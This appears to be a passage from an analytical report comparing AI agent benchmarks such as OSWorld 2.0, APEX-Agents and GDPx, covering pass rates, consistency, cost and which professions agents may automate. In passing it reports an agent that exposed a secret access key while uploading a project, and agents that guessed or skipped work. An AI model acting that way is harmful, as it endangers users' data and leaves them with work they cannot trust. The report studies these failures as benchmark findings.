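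The number of parts matters a lot. If 84.2% is indeed a full pass rate, an agent that treated each of the roughly four criteria in APEX-Agents as an independent check would have to get each one right about 95.8% of the time. With the same reliability on the 27 checkpoints of a typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow, its full pass rate would be

0.958²⁷ ≈ 31%.

Much of the gap in scores between the two tests could come from the number of steps that must go right, even if no single step in OSWorld 2.0 is harder. Opus 5 scores above 31%, which would be expected if its mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks.

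GDPval asks for less than either, because a product only has to match another expert's, and both could contain errors. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* goes further and compares AI products only with each other. It turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of D points means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the comparisons. Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of the time. A client might still reject both products. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), which ranks models by which spreadsheets people prefer, found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow best practice when finance experts checked their work.

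An agent can also pass a task in full while causing damage that doesn't affect its score. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes an agent that uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key in the process. The paper reports such side effects separately from the score. AutomationBench tests routine work in business software. In the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule along the way.

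APEX-Agents 1.1 adds a measure that ALE lacks: whether an agent passes the same task every time. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its runs, the best result of any model. On a single attempt it passed no more than the leader's 68.6%. If its successes had fallen at random across the tasks, it would have passed all four runs on at most

0.686⁴ ≈ 22%

of them. Its successes were therefore concentrated on tasks it could do dependably. That is the pattern that lets an employer check less, provided that the employer can find out which tasks those are.

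### Why long workflows fail

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, estimated how long each OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes a skilled person. In the first results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows that take less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. Partial scores stayed high, so the agents still got much of the work right.

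One of the workflows, an expense claim, shows how agents fail. The agent has to read the company's policy, find the correct amount among messy receipts, match it to a bank charge and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives halfway through and changes the claim. Two pieces of evidence conflict, and the agent should ask the user about them before submitting. None of these steps is difficult on its own, but XLANG Lab found that agents forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked.

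Newer models have probably raised the limit. About 69.6% of the workflows take a person more than an hour. An agent that failed all of those could score at most 30.4%, so Opus 5's score of 44.33% means it completed at least a fifth of them. But the leaderboard also lists Opus 5 at 31.43% with the same effort level, which would put the minimum at only about 1.5%. The test had a new release in August, and the two entries may come from different versions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% in the first results, so the gain since then is about 24 points or 11, depending on which entry is used.

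Across different tests, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how often agents succeed at it. ALE's projects took experts days or weeks, yet its top pass rate is slightly higher than that of OSWorld 2.0, whose median workflow takes people 1.6 hours. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. A likely explanation is that long work is hard for agents when the extra hours add details that must be consistent with each other, and much less hard when the hours go into drawing or typing.

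### Tools, effort and price

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 see the computer only through screenshots, although they can open a command line on the screen. This seems to favour different models than ALE does. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate on ALE in June but completed only 13.0% of OSWorld 2.0, behind Opus 4.8 with 20.6% and Opus 4.7 with 18.2%. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code and files, and was weaker when a condition appeared only on the screen. This habit is less of a disadvantage on ALE, where most tasks don't have a graphical program as their main tool. Settings explain part of the reversal, though, because Opus 4.8 matched GPT-5.5 on ALE when it was run again.

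The product a model runs in affects its score on MBABench 2.0 too. According to Snorkel AI, Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks (16) in Codex and 7.9% (eight) in ChatGPT. These counts are small enough that luck could account for some of the gap, but a customer who tried only the ChatGPT version would have a much lower opinion of the model.

A model's effort setting can change its score as much as switching to a new model does. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Opus 5.5 at 35 on its general index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 scored 18.8% at low effort and 44.3% at maximum effort.

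On ALE, price was hardly an obstacle to using agents. OSWorld 2.0 gives a different picture. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per workflow in its best configuration, which comes to $351 for each one it completed. Since the median workflow takes a person 1.6 hours, an employer would have been paying the equivalent of about $220 an hour, before anyone had checked which fifth of the results were right. Prices have since come down. Steel.dev, a site that tracks these scores, lists an agent from the company Simular at $15.70 per workflow with 28.25% completed. That works out at $56 per completed workflow, or about $35 an hour. (Simular helped to build the test.)

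### Which work becomes feasible first

Comparing professions within a single test gives the best evidence of which might become automatable first, because the grader and the models stay the same. On APEX-Agents, the top scores in November were 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in investment banking and 76.7% in law. Other tests don't show the same order. The top score on SnorkelLegal is well above the top score on SnorkelFinance 2.0, and scores in both law and finance were near zero on GDPx at its launch. I would not trust a ranking of professions from any of these tests.

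The results are more consistent when tasks are ranked by type of work. Agents do best when they find something in a set of documents and report it. They do less well when they must reconcile documents that disagree, and worst when they must build a complete product with many connected parts, such as a financial model. Finance Agent v2 shows this pattern within one field, and the four legal tests fit it too. If this pattern continues, AI will be able to do the research part of many professions before it can do all the work of any one of them. A junior analyst who mostly looks things up would then be more exposed to automation than a colleague who builds the models.

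Agents in these tests also often failed to look for relevant information or correct their mistakes, a weakness that has little to do with any profession. Tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 hide some of the client's preferences in emails and other files, and the instructions tell agents that such information exists. Bennett and colleagues report that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol still searched the messages in only about 15% of their runs. Kimi K3's pass rate on a task was 29.7 points higher when it searched. In OSWorld 2.0, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. The agent that skipped most of the chest X-rays in ALE behaved similarly.

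It is hard to tell from ALE alone whether agents failed because they lacked expert knowledge or because they had poor working habits. The other tests somewhat support the explanation that poor habits were the cause. Habits are probably quicker to fix than gaps in knowledge, because a developer can train an agent to look through the files and check its work without hiring experts in 55 fields.

These scores are a weaker guide to where money is spent. XLANG Lab used wage data to estimate the economic weight of its tasks. Document preparation had the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and database work at 17.8% and financial and operational analysis at 16.3%. These figures reflect what employers pay people for such work, not what anyone has paid an agent to do it.

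### Recent gains that ALE hardly registers

In late November, the newest GPT and Claude models roughly doubled their predecessors' scores on GDPx. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 9.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, up from Fable 5.1's 8.5%. On ALE v1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% on GDPx, far below GPT-6.2 Astra, but is within two points of it on ALE.

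Changes in safety filters could explain some of the rise on GDPx. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, though the model itself refused some of the tasks that the old filters had blocked. But Fable 5.2's score also jumped on the Remote Labor Index while barely rising on ALE. Freelance work rarely involves cybersecurity or biology, so filters probably don't explain that difference.

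ALE v1.1 may therefore have become less sensitive to differences between the best models, even though they still fail more than half of its tasks. Faulty graders would have this effect, since no model can pass a task whose grading script rejects correct work. The same would happen if the leading models could all do some of the tasks and none of them could do the rest. A forecaster who followed only ALE this autumn would have seen progress of about two points a month and could easily have missed that the same models were doubling their scores on harder work.
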